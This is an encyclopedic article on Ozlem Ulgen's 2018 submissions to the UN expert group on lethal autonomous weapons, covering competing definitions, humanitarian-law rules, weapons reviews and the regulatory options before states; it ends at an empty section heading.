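# Ozlem Ulgen's submissions to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons

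## The UN talks up to early 2018 and Ulgen's part in them

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are commonly described as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention, though states had not agreed on a definition by 2018. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations arms treaty. Ozlem Ulgen, an international lawyer then at Birmingham City University in Britain, wrote two reports for those talks in 2018. The first, in April, covered how to define and regulate the weapons, and the second, in August, covered command responsibility, which is the criminal liability of commanders and civilian superiors who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates.

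### The convention and its expert group

States adopted the CCW in 1980. Reaching Critical Will's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* gives its full title, which refers to weapons deemed "Excessively Injurious or to Have Indiscriminate Effects". The convention's restrictions are in separate protocols, five so far, on subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States can therefore deal with a new kind of weapon by negotiating another protocol, without reopening the treaty. The parties meet every year and, as the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains, hold a larger review conference every fifth year.

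The UN first took up autonomous weapons as a human rights issue rather than an arms control one. Acheson (2018), in *Human control for human rights*, dates the start to 2013, when the Human Rights Council considered a report by Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. That same year, non-governmental organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a pre-emptive ban, according to the Vienna disarmament centre VCDNP (2018). The CCW's parties then held three informal meetings of experts, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Participants exchanged views but did not negotiate. Attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then 94, according to Wareham (2018) in *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's account of the April 2018 session.

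In December 2016 the review conference moved the subject into a formal body. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017), the conference set up an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts (the Group), gave it ten days of meetings in 2017 and made the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill its chair. The Dutch peace organisation PAX quotes the Group's task in *Crunch Time* (2019): to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The Group could recommend a treaty or a protocol to the parties, but it could not negotiate one without a new mandate from them.

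The Group lost its earlier 2017 session because some states had not paid their contributions and, SIPRI reports, UN rules required all the money for a meeting in advance. It first met on 13–17 November. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, published by the Danish institute DIIS, reports that differences over how to define autonomy took up most of that week. Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* records two conclusions the Group adopted that mattered later: international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS, and states remain responsible for deploying any new weapon in armed conflict.

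The parties then gave the Group ten more days, which it divided between 9–13 April and 27–31 August 2018. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists four topics for the year: how to characterise the weapons, the human element in the use of lethal force, military applications of the technology, and policy options. Judging by their titles, Ulgen's April report relates to the first and last topics, and her August report to the human element.

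### What consensus means for the Group

Every party to the CCW is a member of the group of governmental experts, as UNODA's *Meetings of the Group of Governmental Experts* explains. Other states, international organisations, civil society and academics may also attend. Wareham counted 84 states in April 2018.

Under the 2017 decision the Group must "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus", which in practice means that no party objects. A single state can therefore block a proposal to start negotiations, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN seeks to retain human control over force* points out. By Wareham's count, 26 states supported a ban by the end of the April session, but France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States explicitly rejected any move to negotiate new law, and even a larger majority could not have overruled them.

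Consensus also affects what the Group can put in its reports. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that some delegations thought a working definition essential, while others thought the lack of one should not hold up progress. Longer and more contested material went into an annexed summary for which the chair alone took responsibility. Even so, delegations approved the report only at 1.15 a.m. after the last scheduled day, and UNA-UK's *Minority of states block progress on regulating killer robots* notes that the report's only recommendation was to continue the existing mandate. An idea from an outside lawyer could enter the agreed text only if the chair or a delegation took it up and no other delegation objected.

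### Working papers and academics' papers

Gill asked states to prepare for the 2018 sessions by submitting working papers. The CCW does not accept working papers from non-governmental organisations, according to Wareham; its website only linked to the Campaign's briefing note for delegates. The fourteen numbered working papers listed in the annexes to the United Nations report of the session are consistent with this. Thirteen come from states or groups of states, and one from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a recognised role in humanitarian law.

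An academic could still submit a paper to delegates. The Group named four main routes for outside expertise: experts inside national delegations, panels invited by the chair, side events, and open calls for contributions on the CCW website. Ulgen's reports probably came through the open calls. *Technological Innovations and the Changing Character of Warfare*, Ulgen's 2019 article on the Geneva Conventions, cites both reports and gives the UN's web page for the 2018 sessions as their location.

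Ulgen's reports had considerably lower standing than the working papers. A working paper carries a UN document number and a government's name, and the Group formally recorded that it had "considered" the documents in the annexes. Ulgen's reports have no such number and are not in the annexes. The Group expressed appreciation for civil society in general terms, without naming papers. Nothing in the Group's own report indicates that it commissioned or adopted Ulgen's texts, though a reader could easily infer this from the 2019 footnotes, which label each one a "UN GGE LAWS Report" (GGE is the usual abbreviation for the Group).

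### Three rules on attack

Ulgen's legal argument draws mainly on Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of the treaty's rules come up throughout the debate on autonomous weapons.

Distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. If a person's status is unclear, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian, and Article 52(3) sets a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2018) illustrates the difficulty of telling civilians from combatants with Noel Sharkey's earlier examples of insurgents burying their dead and children forced to carry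 rifles. Recognising either scene requires an understanding of social situations, which a human observer can draw on, as well as the ability to detect people and rifles.

Proportionality (Articles 51(5)(b) and 57) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The rule allows some civilian deaths but sets no ratio. Noel Sharkey separates an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem, which software might solve, is choosing the munition likely to kill the fewest children in a strike near a school. The hard problem is deciding whether the military advantage justifies any strike near the school, which requires someone to weigh that advantage against civilian harm without a common unit.

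Under the rule on precautions in attack (Article 57), those who plan or decide on an attack must verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm as far as feasible, and hold back if they expect the harm to be excessive. Ulgen reads "those who plan or decide" as human commanders and superiors. This reading does not depend on the state of technology, whereas Sharkey's judgement that machines cannot apply distinction or proportionality rests at least partly on what computer systems could do in 2018 and what seemed likely to follow.

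### Ulgen's work before the reports

In 2018 Ulgen taught at Birmingham City University's law school. The 2019 article lists the post as Reader in International Law and Ethics. The University of Nottingham, where Ulgen is now Associate Professor in Law, lists earlier lectureships at Sheffield and Aberdeen and visiting fellowships at Cambridge.

Two earlier articles led towards the reports. One, published in *The Military Law and the Law of War Review* in 2016/17, dealt with the period before a weapon enters service. It discussed the duty of care in domestic common law together with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which obliges a state to check whether a new weapon would break international law. That check involves the judgement of people far from any battlefield, among whom Ulgen later included designers, programmers, manufacturers and private contractors. The other article discussed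 interim measures against "robot weapons".

Ulgen had also made an ethical case against autonomous weapons, which Sharkey cites in a 2016 version. The version published in 2020, *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, takes two strands from Kant. In the first, dignity is a status that brings rights and duties. Ulgen argues that autonomous weapons deny the equality of persons, because combatants on one side withdraw from physical risk while the people they target face more of it, and that the weapons weaken the duty not to harm others. In the second, dignity means respectful treatment, and Ulgen argues that replacing human combatants with machines debases human life by treating people as disposable objects. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objects to arguments of this kind because he thinks dignity belongs to individuals and not to the human species, so a general complaint about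 leaving the decision to kill to machines misuses the word. Sharkey passes on an anonymous reviewer's reply that each such decision concerns a particular person and can violate that person's dignity. The reply seems sound, though Ulgen's point about equality hardly needs it. That point leaves open why an autonomous weapon should offend dignity more than a remotely controlled missile does. Sharkey favours a ban but does not think dignity is the most compelling ground for one.

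### The record of Ulgen's contributions

The written record consists of two reports. "Definition and Regulation of LAWS" is 24 pages long and dated 5 April 2018, four days before the April session opened. "Command Responsibility and LAWS" is 10 pages long and dated 22 August 2018, five days before the August session. These details come from the footnotes of Ulgen's 2019 article. An independent source, Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, also lists the April report under Ulgen's name and law school. Reaching Critical Will is the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and its list groups the report with papers from the Campaign, research groups and other academics, separately from the states' working papers. The August report is not on that list, and the evidence for it is Ulgen's own citation.

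There is no documented contribution from Ulgen to the Group's first meeting in November 2017. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists speakers and panellists, including six people on a panel about law and ethics, but not Ulgen or Birmingham City University. The 2019 article cites what many delegations said that week, day by day, but its source is the UN's online recordings, so the citations do not show that Ulgen attended.

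It is unclear whether Ulgen took part in the 2018 talks. The United Nations report lists Birmingham City University among the participating institutions, but it doesn't name individuals or say which of the two sessions they attended. Ulgen was not one of the experts on the Group's panels, which all dealt with military applications of the technology. But Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* has an entry for 28 August, in the debate on the human element, that reads "University of Birmingham (Ms.)". The University of Birmingham is a different institution and is not listed as a participant in the Group's report. The entry may well be a mistake for Birmingham City University, and the speaker may have been Ulgen, whose report on command responsibility was then six days old, but this is only a plausible guess because the list gives no name. The list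 has no entry from either university for April.

UNODA's overview of the 2018 sessions refers to a side-event schedule for each, but no available record connects Ulgen with a side event. The speakers Wareham names for the Campaign's two April briefings came from its member organisations, except for two guests: the chair of the ethics council of Norway's state pension fund and the defence analyst Paul Scharre.

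Searches turn up citations of both reports and the April listing, but not the texts, so the reports' content is known only through the 2019 article. In that article, Ulgen cites the April report and the article on dignity together for a description of LAWS. Ulgen cites the April report again for the claim that such weapons affect distinction, proportionality, precautions and the attribution of responsibility, and cites the August report in a footnote to the passage on command responsibility.

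## April 2018: how Ulgen defined autonomous weapons

Ulgen's 2019 article cites the April report for a one-sentence description of LAWS. In it, Ulgen describes weapons that rely on artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics and have "varying degrees of autonomy". The autonomy concerns four steps of an attack, which Ulgen calls critical functions: target acquisition, tracking, selection and the attack itself. These weapons also remove people from the decision to use lethal force, "to some extent or even fully". The April report may have qualified this description or worded it differently.

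### The parts of the definition

The reference to AI and robotics limits Ulgen's definition to weapons that use these technologies. This excludes anti-personnel mines, which contain neither AI nor a robot, even though they kill without anyone choosing the victim and UNODA's *What are LAWS?* counts mines among weapons with autonomous functions. The drawback is that someone then has to decide what counts as AI. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Short ICRAC Statement at the April 2018 CCW GGE*, speaking for an academic group that campaigns on robot weapons, warned delegates against this, because the computing method behind a weapon's autonomy makes no difference to the questions they had to settle. The United States' *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) similarly notes that the law of war does not distinguish between rockets that burn solid fuel and those that burn liquid fuel.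 Ulgen does not seem to apply the condition strictly, since the 2019 article's examples of military AI and robotics include Phalanx, a naval gun that dates from around 1980 and works by preset rules.

Ulgen's four critical functions cover more of an attack than the two in the ICRC's definition. Peter Burt's *Off the Leash*, a November 2018 report for the campaign group Drone Wars UK, quotes the ICRC's definition as "a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention". Acquiring a target means finding it with sensors, and tracking means following it. Ulgen's definition can include a weapon whose software does both while a person still decides whether to fire, which the ICRC's definition leaves out.

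Whether Ulgen's definition covers a weapon that only tracks targets automatically depends on how the words "to some extent" are read. On a strict reading, the weapon fails the last part of the definition because it removes nobody from the decision to use force. On a looser reading, it qualifies because software that finds and follows a target has taken over some of the judgement that leads to that decision. Ulgen's treatment of drones fits only the looser reading.

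Ulgen keeps the word "lethal" but, in the dignity article, counts injury and suffering as lethal harm alongside death. Switzerland, Ireland, Austria, Sweden and Canada had by then begun to see the word as unhelpful, according to Pytlak's (2018) Reaching Critical Will report on the April debate, *Still in pursuit of the unizonk*. The ICRC preferred to speak of the use of force, in line with existing law.

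Ulgen's definition does not require a weapon to learn, behave unpredictably or lack an off switch. Several states wanted such conditions, each of which would have excluded some weapons from the discussion. Leaving out the off-switch condition is consistent with Ulgen's view that a simple on/off control is not adequate human control.

### Armed drones as semi-autonomous weapons

In the dignity article, Ulgen divides the broad class of autonomous weapons into semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons combine some autonomy in certain critical functions with human input or remote control, and Ulgen's example is the armed drone. Autonomous weapons have "higher levels of independent thinking" in those functions and need no human input. The broad class therefore includes armed drones even when a person is flying them.

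Ulgen's examples fit the definition poorly. One example of an autonomous weapon is the X-47B, an experimental US Navy jet, which Ulgen cites for its ability to take off, land and refuel in the air by itself. None of these is a critical function on Ulgen's list. The UN Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) records delegations saying that a highly autonomous machine may have no autonomy in its critical functions, while a semi-autonomous one may have a great deal. Ulgen also lists 3D-printed weapons as autonomous, although how a weapon is made has no bearing on who selects its targets.

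Ulgen argues on legal and diplomatic grounds that drones fall within the Group's remit. The legal argument starts from a 2013 Harvard manual on air and missile warfare, which defines "means of warfare" to include weapons platforms as well as weapons. On that definition, an unmanned aircraft that launches a missile, or guides one to its target, is itself a means of warfare. Ulgen criticises states that exclude platforms from their legal reviews of new weapons. On the diplomatic side, Ulgen writes that several states regard such aircraft as semi-autonomous weapons within the Group's mandate. The footnote cites only an earlier article of Ulgen's, but the April debate offers some support. Cuba wanted any new instrument to cover drones, and Egypt described LAWS as an umbrella term that could extend to weapons under full human control, "like drones".

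The mandate also supports considering armed drones, because it refers to emerging technologies "in the area of" LAWS, which is broader than LAWS alone. The Group could therefore study armed drones without deciding that they are LAWS, which is a more modest claim than Ulgen's classification makes.

### The chair's four approaches

Gill opened the April session with four ways to characterise the weapons. He asked delegations to keep any characterisation understandable and to avoid prejudging how states might regulate the weapons or stigmatising the technology.

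The separative approach sorts characteristics into those relevant to the CCW and those that are not. France favoured identifying the irrelevant ones because this quickly shows what the talks are not about. Pakistan also preferred this approach but reached a very different result. It counted any system that can kill without human input as LAWS, so the approach evidently does not determine how broad the definition will be.

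Under the cumulative approach, states put every proposed characteristic on a master list and then test each against technical, legal and humanitarian, or political and security criteria. Germany leaned towards this approach. Austria thought technical and cumulative definitions unhelpful and wanted to start from how much human control is necessary.

The accountability approach looks at which functions and decisions people hand over to a machine, in what context, and whether states and individuals can still answer for the outcome. According to the chair's written summary, it avoids levels of autonomy, but Pytlak's account of the oral presentation includes them among the approach's benchmarks, so delegates may not have clearly understood the proposal.

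With the purpose-oriented approach, states start with the consequences they want or fear and work back to the characteristics. Gill cited Mexico's preference for a law-centred definition as an example. Estonia similarly wanted definitions to follow from policy.

Ulgen's definition, written before the session, comes closest to the accountability approach because it is based on functions and on the human role in the decision. But it also relies on degrees of autonomy, without specifying the point at which autonomy becomes a problem. According to the chair's summary, delegations agreed that autonomy is a spectrum but found that point hard to identify. Brazil wanted the Group to fix it, while Sierra Leone thought the search for it unhelpful because designers can raise or lower autonomy gradually.

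### Rival definitions in 2017 and 2018

The United States thought the Group needed no working definition, because lawyers write definitions for particular rules and the Group had no rule yet. It nevertheless offered the Pentagon's internal definitions as an illustration. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, though it may acquire, track and prioritise them automatically. This category resembles Ulgen's semi-autonomous group, except that Ulgen counts these weapons as a type of autonomous weapon.

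The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Retaining human control of weapons systems* (2018) defines a LAWS as a system that identifies, selects and applies force to targets without meaningful human control. Such control requires predictable technology, an informed user and a chance to intervene in time. The Campaign did not want to cover every weapon with some autonomy in its critical functions. It accepted that sensors and algorithms might direct force at particular objects if a commander had identified the target and controlled the attack as a whole.

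British doctrine defined autonomy much more narrowly. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDP 0-30.2*, in force in 2018, a system was "autonomous" only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and could choose its own course of action. A system that followed preset rules was only "automated", however complex the rules. The ministry added that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and might never do so. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee called this definition "clearly out of step" with those of other countries, according to *Lords AI committee* by the British campaign group Article 36. The ministry later withdrew the doctrine.

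France agreed that LAWS did not yet exist and excluded automated and remotely controlled systems. Russia took a similar position in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), dated the day before Ulgen's report. It opposed any discussion of drones as LAWS and objected to a definition based only on identifying and hitting targets, because that would include weapons already in service. The same paper quotes a Russian defence ministry working definition that covers unmanned equipment operating "under remote control by an operator, autonomously" or by a mix of both. An armed drone is an autonomous weapons system under that definition, so the ministry's internal usage was broader than the position Russia's diplomats defended.

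China listed five characteristics: lethality, no human control at any point in the task, no way to stop the device once it has started, indiscriminate effect, and an ability to learn and expand its functions beyond human expectations. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that a weapon with an off switch, or one that can tell legitimate targets from others, would fall outside this definition. The Chinese military's dictionary defines AI weapons far more broadly, as any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically.

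The Dutch definition fell between these positions. According to The Cipher Brief, it covered weapons that select and engage targets matching preset criteria after a human decides to deploy them, if nobody can stop the attack once it is launched. It did not require the weapons to be able to learn or understand intent.

### A naval gun and an armed drone

Two weapons in service in 2018 show how much these definitions differ. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against incoming missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode, it detects an object, calculates from its speed and course whether it is a threat, tracks it and fires. The crew decide when to turn the gun on and can stop it, although they may have only seconds to do so. The other is a remotely piloted drone such as the Reaper. A crew on the ground flies it, chooses the target and releases the weapon, while software may handle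 tasks such as take-off, holding altitude and operating some sensors.

| Definition | Phalanx in automatic mode | Remotely piloted armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| Ulgen | Included: it performs all four critical functions | Included as semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | Included: it selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Excluded: a person selects the target and fires |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Probably excluded, if the commander has set the type of target and controls the whole attack | Excluded: the crew control each attack |
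| UK Ministry of Defence | Excluded: it follows preset rules and is only automated | Excluded: a pilot flies it and its software only automates tasks |

Of these four definitions, only Ulgen's includes both weapons. The Pentagon's classifies them the same way as the ICRC's. China's excludes both weapons because their crews can stop them.

Ulgen includes drones as a single category, but whether a drone fits Ulgen's definition depends on its equipment. If software picks out possible targets or keeps the camera on a moving vehicle, the drone has some autonomy in acquiring or tracking targets. If the crew do all of that by hand and software only keeps the aircraft level, the drone has no autonomy in any of the four critical functions and should fall outside the definition.

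Phalanx raises a different problem because it mostly shoots at missiles, whereas Ulgen's definition refers to lethal force. Sweden suggested that the Group consider separating weapons aimed at people from those aimed at objects, since some systems operate where they pose little humanitarian risk, such as at sea. In the dignity article, Ulgen is likewise concerned mainly with attacks on people. That concern applies to Phalanx only when it fires at something with people in it, such as a piloted aircraft, yet the 2019 article lists Phalanx without reservation.

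Even the UK Ministry of Defence, which drew the British distinction, had trouble maintaining it. Its *JDN 2/11* (2011) concludes that no drone then in service or development was autonomous. But a later chapter refers to "autonomous weapon systems such as C-RAM", a system in which a land-based version of Phalanx shoots down rockets and mortar rounds.

### Broad and narrow definitions

The best argument for a broad definition is that weapons can be upgraded. Burt calls remotely controlled armed drones a "halfway house" to autonomous weapons because manufacturers can add new features to an existing aircraft. A definition that covers only full autonomy takes effect after the last upgrade, when a government has already bought the weapon and trained people to use it. Switzerland made a related point in April when it asked states not to rule out systems that can change from semi-autonomous to fully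 autonomous. The group Article 36 argues in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the British approach would let computers make targeting choices repeatedly, as long as nobody claimed that they "understood" an operator's intent.

Weapons in service are also the only ones that can provide evidence about human control. In April, delegations examined a working defence system against rockets, artillery and mortars, and discussed which tasks it automated and when its operators could intervene. If the definition had excluded such systems, the Group would have had to discuss human control almost entirely in the abstract.

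The Group worked by consensus, however, and a government that relies on guns like Phalanx is unlikely to accept a ban that might cover them. The CCW's own 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a precedent for a narrow ban. It forbids lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armed forces use lasers to measure range or guide munitions. States could agree to it partly because it restricted them so little. Russia added the humanitarian argument that automation can make weapons more accurate and so reduce the danger to civilians. If that is true of some existing systems, classing them with a machine that hunts people could discourage their use for no good reason.

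A narrow definition can result in a ban that prohibits almost nothing. Additional Protocol I already outlaws indiscriminate attacks, so China's fourth characteristic limits its list to weapons that nobody could lawfully use. Few commanders would want a weapon they could not stop, and Kania notes that the Chinese military particularly values centralised control. Supporters of such a ban would give up little, and the ban might make every autonomous weapon that lacked one of the five characteristics seem more legitimate.

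Ulgen's definition suits regulation better than a ban. Rules on testing or supervision can become stricter as autonomy increases, so they do not need a single threshold. A ban needs a threshold, and without one Ulgen's wording would cover armed drones and naval defence guns, which is more than the Campaign was asking for. The United States argued that each definition should serve a particular rule. Although it did not draw this conclusion, its argument suggests using a broad definition for what states should examine and a narrower one for what they should prohibit.

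Such an arrangement would still have required agreement on the narrower text. According to ICT4Peace's *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems*, some states already suspected that the insistence on definitions was a "sort of filibuster". DIIS argued that the failure to agree on a definition harmed every state because regulation would fall further behind the technology. The chair's summary of the April meeting records a feeling that several of the hardest points could be discussed later: lethality, the stop button, self-learning and whether LAWS already existed.

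## April 2018: how Ulgen wanted the weapons regulated

Two short descriptions indicate what the April report covered on regulation. *Promoting Human Dignity Worldwide*, a case study Birmingham City University wrote for Britain's national assessment of university research, credits the report with helping states to "review the merits of regulatory proposals". Ulgen's profile at the University of Nottingham mentions reports "reviewing regulatory models". Both suggest that Ulgen compared options other people had put forward, but neither names the options or Ulgen's preference. The case study needs some caution because the university had an interest in showing that its research influenced policy, and because the case study also credits the report with helping states reach a common definition of LAWS, although they had not agreed on one.

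The 2019 article is the best guide to Ulgen's argument, though Ulgen finished it more than a year after the April report and may have changed emphasis. In it, Ulgen argues that existing law already applies to LAWS and that states should apply it better, mainly by accepting some international check on their legal reviews of new weapons. The article does not call for a ban or a treaty, and it mentions new rules, binding or not, only as a question before the Group.

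### Nature and use

According to Ulgen, international humanitarian law restricts new weapons in two ways. First, it prohibits some because of their nature. Under Additional Protocol I, a weapon is unlawful if it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering (Article 35(2)), or if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires (Article 51(4)). Separate treaties prohibit particular weapons, such as chemical weapons and blinding lasers. Second, the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions govern the use of weapons that are not prohibited.

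Ulgen describes a weapon that fails on any of the protocol's three grounds as indiscriminate, which merges the rule against indiscriminate weapons with the rule against unnecessary suffering. A weapon can cause unnecessary suffering even when it hits the soldier its user aimed at. The difference matters for LAWS because many of them would fire ordinary bullets or missiles, and the wounds are no worse when software picks the target. Whether someone can direct such a weapon at a military objective depends heavily on the setting. Software that reliably recognises warships on the open sea may be useless in a village. The law would therefore restrict LAWS mostly through the rules about use, which Ulgen thinks require people who can verify targets, limit the effects of an attack and abort it.

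Ulgen adds that humans must be able to monitor, supervise and deactivate every weapon, or it falls outside military command and control. Software that helps a combatant assess targets is not necessarily unlawful, provided it supplements human judgement and does not replace it. If states accepted the requirement for human control, existing law would already rule out a weapon that nobody could switch off. But the requirement is not explicit in any article of Additional Protocol I. Ulgen infers it from duties that the protocol places on commanders and planners, and a government that wanted such a weapon could dispute the inference.

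### The Martens Clause

If a weapon fits no existing prohibition, Ulgen relies on the Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble of the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. Its modern form, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom and of "the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty rule applies. The CCW's preamble also contains a version.

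Smaller states wanted the law to treat people who took up arms against an occupying army as lawful combatants, but the great powers disagreed and the smaller states could not win a majority. The Martens Clause got around this deadlock by letting lawyers work out these people's protection case by case. Ulgen applies the same idea to technology, arguing that states must assess a new weapon against the interests of humanity even if nobody has yet used, regulated or prohibited it.

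The International Court of Justice gave Ulgen some support in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which called the Martens clause "an effective means of addressing rapid evolution of military technology". Ecuador, Brazil, Greece and Sierra Leone were among the states that raised the clause in the talks on LAWS. Yet the same opinion suggests that the clause settles little by itself. The court found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to humanitarian law, but could not decide whether it would be unlawful for a state whose survival was at stake. If the principles of humanity and public conscience did not settle that question, they are unlikely to settle whether a gun with target-recognition software is lawful. Government lawyers can cite the clause as a reason to examine a weapon that no treaty mentions, but they still have to decide for themselves whether the weapon is lawful.

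### Article 36 reviews and the problem of platforms

Government lawyers examine new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty starts with research, and Ulgen considers this crucial because designers may introduce autonomous functions at that stage. The United States has not joined the protocol but, according to Ulgen, recognises a duty under customary law to review its weapons.

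Article 36 does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so each state decides what to review. Ulgen gives the example of armed drones, which some states treat as "platforms", meaning vehicles that carry weapons. Ulgen cites US military rules from 1979 and 2011 as evidence that American reviews exclude platforms, and says the British approach has the same result. This exclusion does little harm with an ordinary aircraft, because lawyers review the missile and a pilot decides where to send it. But if the new software that chooses an autonomous aircraft's targets is part of the platform, the review would miss it and cover only the missile, which lawyers may have approved years ago.

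Ulgen's evidence for the example is weaker than the reasoning. Both American texts predate the Pentagon's November 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, so they provide little evidence of practice in 2018. For Britain, Ulgen cites a paragraph of the 2011 doctrine note under which drones do not count as autonomous, but this does not show that military lawyers never reviewed them.

Even when a state carries out a review, it need not share the result, and its finding does not bind anyone else. Two governments could review the same aircraft, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with Article 36. Ulgen therefore calls the system "effectively a self-regulation model". In Britain, for example, serving military lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre conduct the reviews, and their findings are used in writing the instructions for each weapon, according to a government answer in Parallel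 Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. These lawyers presumably know the equipment well, but they work for the ministry that wants to use it. Ulgen also notes that reviews do not settle whether states should bring such technology into war at all.

### International oversight and repeated reviews

Ulgen writes that stronger reviews of new technologies "will more than likely require some form of international monitoring or oversight". Ulgen does not name a body in the article or say what would happen if it disagreed with a government. Monitoring could mean as little as an annual statement that a state had carried out its reviews, while oversight suggests that someone could question the findings. States could start making annual statements voluntarily. A body with authority over them would need their consent, most likely through a treaty or a CCW protocol, but Ulgen does not discuss this.

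Ulgen is more specific about when states should review a weapon. A single review before purchase can become outdated, because new software or sensors can change the weapon and a system that learns may change during use. Ulgen wants ongoing reviews that cover modifications and the performance of "dynamic learning systems", and that involve a weapon's designers and makers at different stages of its life. But the article gives no threshold for a new review. A correction to a navigation program and a new method of recognising targets are both modifications, and having lawyers review every modification would be very slow. Still, any government could adopt repeated reviews without waiting for the others, which makes this the more practical part of the proposal.

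Two earlier articles discuss using courts to provide the outside check that Article 36 lacks. In *Pre-deployment Common Law Duty of Care and Article 36 Obligations*, Ulgen asks whether combatants and civilians could enforce the review duty in domestic courts. Ulgen starts from *Smith v Ministry of Defence*, a 2013 British case that included negligence claims over missing equipment for telling friendly vehicles from enemy ones. The UK Supreme Court held that combat immunity, which shields the government from claims about combat, does not cover acts before deployment or active combat. Ulgen asks whether the government might therefore owe a duty of care when it tests and buys autonomous weapons, possibly even to civilians the weapons later injure.

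The other article, *"World Community Interest" Approach to Interim Measures on "Robot Weapons"* (Ulgen, 2016), argues that robot weapons, like nuclear tests, raise an issue that affects humanity beyond the states in dispute, and that the ICJ should be able to order interim measures. In 1973, while cases brought by Australia and New Zealand were pending, the court ordered France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fall-out on their territory. An interim order on robot weapons would come closer to a halt than anything in the 2019 article, but it would not be a ban, because a state would first have to bring a case and the order would lapse when the case ended. France also continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 despite the court's order.

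### The options before the Group in 2018

After the first day of the April session, Pytlak (2018) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2* potentially significant differences over what the Group should produce. The main positions appear in the working papers that Reaching Critical Will lists for the year, Wareham's account of the April debate, and the 2017 papers that Ulgen cites.

| Option | Main backers | Effect on the law |
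|---|---|---|
| Legally binding instrument | Austria, Brazil and Chile; the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries | New obligations for states that join |
| Pre-emptive ban | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots; 26 states by April | New prohibition |
| Political declaration, then a code of conduct | France and Germany | None directly; a political commitment |
| Better weapons reviews | Argentina, Australia, the Netherlands and Switzerland | Better use of an existing duty |
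| No new law | United States, Russia, Israel and the United Kingdom | None |

These options overlapped, since a binding instrument might contain a ban or only rules on testing and supervision. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate on "legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns", which left open whether the instrument would include a ban. France could support a declaration while refusing to negotiate new law, because a declaration would not be legally binding.

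Ulgen agrees with supporters of a treaty or a ban that people must exercise judgement in decisions to use lethal force. In the 2019 article, though, Ulgen derives that requirement from existing law and does not ask for a new prohibition. Ulgen also neither endorses nor rejects the proposed Franco-German declaration, noting only that its reference to international law would include the Martens Clause. Such a declaration could repeat the principles Ulgen relies on, but would not by itself entitle anyone outside a government to question that government's weapons reviews.

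Ulgen's position is closest to that of the states that wanted better reviews. Argentina's paper was about strengthening review mechanisms, which is also Ulgen's aim. Ulgen cites the Dutch-Swiss paper of 2017 as evidence that some states leave out platforms. Unlike those who wanted better reviews, Ulgen doubts that national reviews can be enough while each government judges its own weapons.

Ulgen agrees with the United States and Russia that existing law covers new weapons, but not that states need no further regulation. Ulgen is also more sceptical about the technology. The United States submitted a paper on its humanitarian benefits, whereas Ulgen had called the hope of fewer casualties speculative in the 2016 article and pointed to a gap between the supposed precision of drones and the harm they caused.

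Several delegations feared that restrictions would hold back useful civilian technology. Ulgen replies that the intended civilian and military uses are clearly separate. This is too confident, since the same article describes China's policy of sharing research between universities, companies and the military. A reviewer can identify the purpose of a finished weapon much more easily than that of an image-recognition program that both a hospital and an army might use.

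Many states called for a treaty or a political declaration in August, according to ICT4Peace (2018), but the Group adopted neither.

### The secrecy of weapons reviews

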